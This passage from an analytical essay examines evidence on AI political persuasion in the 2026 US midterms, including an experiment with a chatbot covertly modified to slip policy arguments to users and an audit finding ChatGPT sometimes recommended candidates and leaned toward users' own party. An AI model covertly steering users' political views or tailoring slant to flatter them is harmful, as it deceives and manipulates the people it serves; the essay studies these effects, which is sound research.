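This comparison assumes that text recipients respond like Kalla's participants and that his 1-point effect isn't a fluke. Persuading people this way also requires control of a popular chatbot, which an ordinary campaign doesn't have. Still, a 1-point effect would be a million people for every 100 million users, with no recruitment costs. The experiment is a good reason to lower estimates that treat every user as a participant in a debate, but not a reason to ignore what a developer could do.

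Kalla also tested hidden persuasion in which the chatbot waited for users to bring up a single policy. An operator could instead have the chatbot raise the policy itself or argue about twenty policies at once. Either would increase exposure but would probably also make users suspicious.

### Influence that nobody intended

Chatbots may influence opinion even when nobody has told them to. Researchers reported in *PNAS Nexus* that AI summaries of historical events, written without any instruction to persuade, slightly shifted readers' opinions. This effect and the effect of Kalla's hidden arguments are both small, but possibly for different reasons. People in a reading experiment have the text in front of them, so exposure is nearly complete and the small shift reflects a mild message. In Kalla's experiment, the message may have been strong but appeared rarely.

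His experiment can't show whether ordinary answers influence people. He compared the modified chatbot with an unmodified one, so any slant that both chatbots share affects both groups and cancels out. Measuring the effect of that slant would require a comparison group that used no chatbot, or used one whose answers researchers had carefully balanced.

*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a Princeton study of ChatGPT's ordinary political answers. The researchers recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent a set of political questions through each person's own account. They asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's slant from −3 (for the Democratic side) to +3 (for the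 Republican side).

Before the election, ChatGPT named one candidate as the better choice in only 2 of 576 answers to people who stated a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked how to vote. About a week after the election, the team asked ChatGPT through 167 users' accounts whom they should have voted for. It named a better choice in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), mostly favouring Democrats. Before the election, 78% of answers to such questions cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but afterwards none did. OpenAI seems to have handled these questions specially during the campaign and then stopped, although the change to the past tense may also have made ChatGPT less cautious.

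With memory on, ChatGPT's answers differed from those without memory by 0.16 standard deviations more than its answers normally vary between attempts. They leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference just short of statistical significance. These preliminary figures measure the text of the answers, not readers' opinions.

If that lean is real, it works in the opposite direction to Kalla's modified chatbot, which always argued against the user. Lazarsfeld's team would have expected such a lean to reinforce opinions rather than convert anyone. A before-and-after survey would easily miss this effect, because a Democrat who stays a Democrat shows no change.

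The audit can't show how often voters ask these questions, because the researchers' software asked them. The Rutgers data give some idea of how people respond to the answers they get. Users objected in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%, Al Jadeed reports. The researchers warn against accepting such answers unchecked. But users who don't object don't necessarily believe the answer. Someone who asks when the polls close has nothing to object to, and someone who thinks an answer is nonsense may close the window.

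### Text messages from AI agents

American campaigns also used AI openly in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a service in which an AI agent texts voters and holds a conversation with anyone who replies. The campaign supplies the speeches and press releases that the agent may use. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trained its agents to imitate deep canvassing, the long, attentive doorstep conversations that Kalla and Broockman had tested in Miami.

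Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said the firm had sent over 3 million texts that led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2% of recipients if each text went to a different person, and more if some people got several. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 AI texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. Both rates are low, though several times what the Yale team achieved with its unpaid advertisement.

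Santalucia also said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. For Vector's 35,000 conversations, that would be 3,500 to 7,000 people. An hour of texting can include long pauses, so it may involve much less attention than an hour of talking. The figures come from the firm, which sells the service, and they measure engagement rather than changes of opinion.

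Campaigns may gain more from learning about voters than from persuading them. Convos.ai, another company in this business, scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again. Using the scores this way could be worthwhile if supporters are the most likely to act, as in the petition experiments. Parsi phoned many of the people who disagreed with him, which is less common.

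He also phoned everyone who had expressed concern about the AI itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion leaves out whether people consider such outreach legitimate. The 35,000 conversations include any voter who replied "is this a robot?" and thought less of the candidate, but no figure counts voters who thought less of the candidate and didn't reply.

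### Advertisements and foreign operations

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that by the last weekend before the vote on 3 November, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 advertisements made with AI. Sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 on such advertisements in 2024.

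One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won, in an election that went heavily to the Democrats. Researchers and strategists found many of the scenes too absurd to believe. Viewers may have seen them as attempts to manipulate them, which would have reduced their trust in the source of the advertisements.

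We can learn little from these advertisements about how persuasive chatbots are. AI produced the pictures, but viewers still got a short video that couldn't answer questions or supply evidence on request. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements, but the experiments did not test AI-made videos like these.

Foreign operations had trouble finding an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Another firm, Alethea, reported that the Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to produce more than 150,000 posts aimed at American, Israeli and French politics. OpenAI described an Iran-linked campaign that had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly about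 US-Iran relations rather than the midterms. American intelligence agencies judged the foreign efforts minimal overall.

If an operation's posts circulate among its own bots, N in the risk formula can be close to zero even if it publishes 150,000 posts, however well the AI writes.

### Why the result can't isolate the effect of AI

The Republicans' defeat does not show that AI advertising failed, even though they bought most of it. Suppose the advertisements gained them 1 point in a state where public discontent lost them 6. They would be down 5 points overall. They would also be down 5 if the advertisements put voters off and lost them 1 point, while discontent lost them 4.

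Campaigns also choose where to spend, and a party that expects to lose a seat may buy more advertisements there, which makes advertising look as if it loses votes. Hitler's choice of venues similarly complicated Selb and Munzert's study of his speeches. Even with about 1,000 counties and towns to compare, they usually couldn't distinguish an effect of about one percentage point from no effect.

Campaigns that text voters could measure the effect better at little expense. A firm with 3 million phone numbers could choose a random tenth not to text, then survey both groups before the election. Afterwards, it could also check public records to see who had voted, though not for whom. Comparing only those who replied to everyone else wouldn't work, because people who chat with a campaign for an hour are unusual to begin with.

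### The argument that real-world persuasion is missing

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-persuades experts in studies, but argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere had such a powerful tool, its effects should be apparent by now. He finds no such effects in the AI advertisements, the text messages, the foreign operations or the hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip-maker Nvidia sell to China. His explanation is that studies are "easy-mode persuasion", in which participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

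Two months before the election, Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, had made a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Rand, who helped run the experiments on national elections, also thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

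There is strong evidence that people's attention is hard to get. Response rates were low in the Yale recruitment trials, in Vector's figures and in Parsi's. The evidence on whether established views are hard to change is more mixed. People barely changed their views of Trump and Harris, but in several studies the participants who disagreed with the chatbot changed their views the most, and even convinced conspiracy theorists lost some confidence in their beliefs. Simon's point seems to apply best to famous candidates, because most voters have already heard the arguments about them.

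Some of Tadepalli's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He argues that effective AI messages would have caused a late swing towards the Republicans that polls partly missed, whereas polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But an advertisement that changed minds in September would already have affected the polls in October. Polls also err for reasons unrelated to advertising, such as which voters answer them, so a four-point underestimate of the Democrats could easily conceal a one-point gain for the Republicans from advertising.

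He also attributes to one campaign both the 1.7% response rate and the claim that 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed for an hour, but CBS News attributes the rate to Parsi's campaign and the claim to Santalucia's. The finding he cites that none of five foreign operations scored above 2 on a six-point impact scale comes from OpenAI's first report on the subject, so it describes the AI systems of 2024.

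One reply is that campaigns have only begun to use AI. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. Chen and colleagues likewise treated exposure as the main limit in 2025 but expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. This is reasonable, but inexperience will no longer be a good explanation if a firm sends 100 million texts in 2028 and the reply rate is still about 1%.

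Some campaigns may also have gone unnoticed. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might come to light only much later. Investigators probably catch clumsy operations more often than skilful ones, so the known cases may understate what is possible. A social media campaign, however, has to reach many people to have much effect, which makes it easier to find. A slanted chatbot's arguments, by contrast, appear only in private conversations. Firms that look for fake accounts would miss them, although an audit through users' own accounts, like the one at Princeton, might detect them.

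Small effects could still matter in close races. In a state with 4 million votes and a margin of 20,000, just over 10,000 people switching sides would reverse the result. Rand told AFP, in the report that Vanguard carried, that about one in 25 Americans in his experiment changed how they said they would vote, though he noted that intentions aren't votes. Even if one in 25 of Vector's 35,000 conversations changed a vote, that would be 1,400 votes across all the firm's clients, far too few to reverse that result. But if 2 million of the state's voters used a chatbot with hidden arguments, and its effect was Kalla's 1 point, 20,000 people would change their minds about a policy. Just over half of them would also have to change their vote to reverse the result, and Kalla and Broockman's earlier work suggests that far fewer would.

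A campaign could fail to win a single voter and still add to a slow loss of trust in institutions. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that this loss is the bigger threat. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Measuring this loss would take surveys over many years, and AI would be only one of many possible causes of any decline.

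The hardest reply to test is that people will come to trust chatbots as they use them for longer. Kalla's experiment is some evidence against this, because the hidden arguments had little persuasive effect over eight weeks of regular use. But participants used a chatbot built for a study, and they may not have trusted it as much as people trust an assistant they have used for years.

The experiment also had no group that received eight weeks of hidden arguments and then the open conversation, so it can't show whether the hidden arguments prepared people to respond to an open appeal, as Ellul would have expected.
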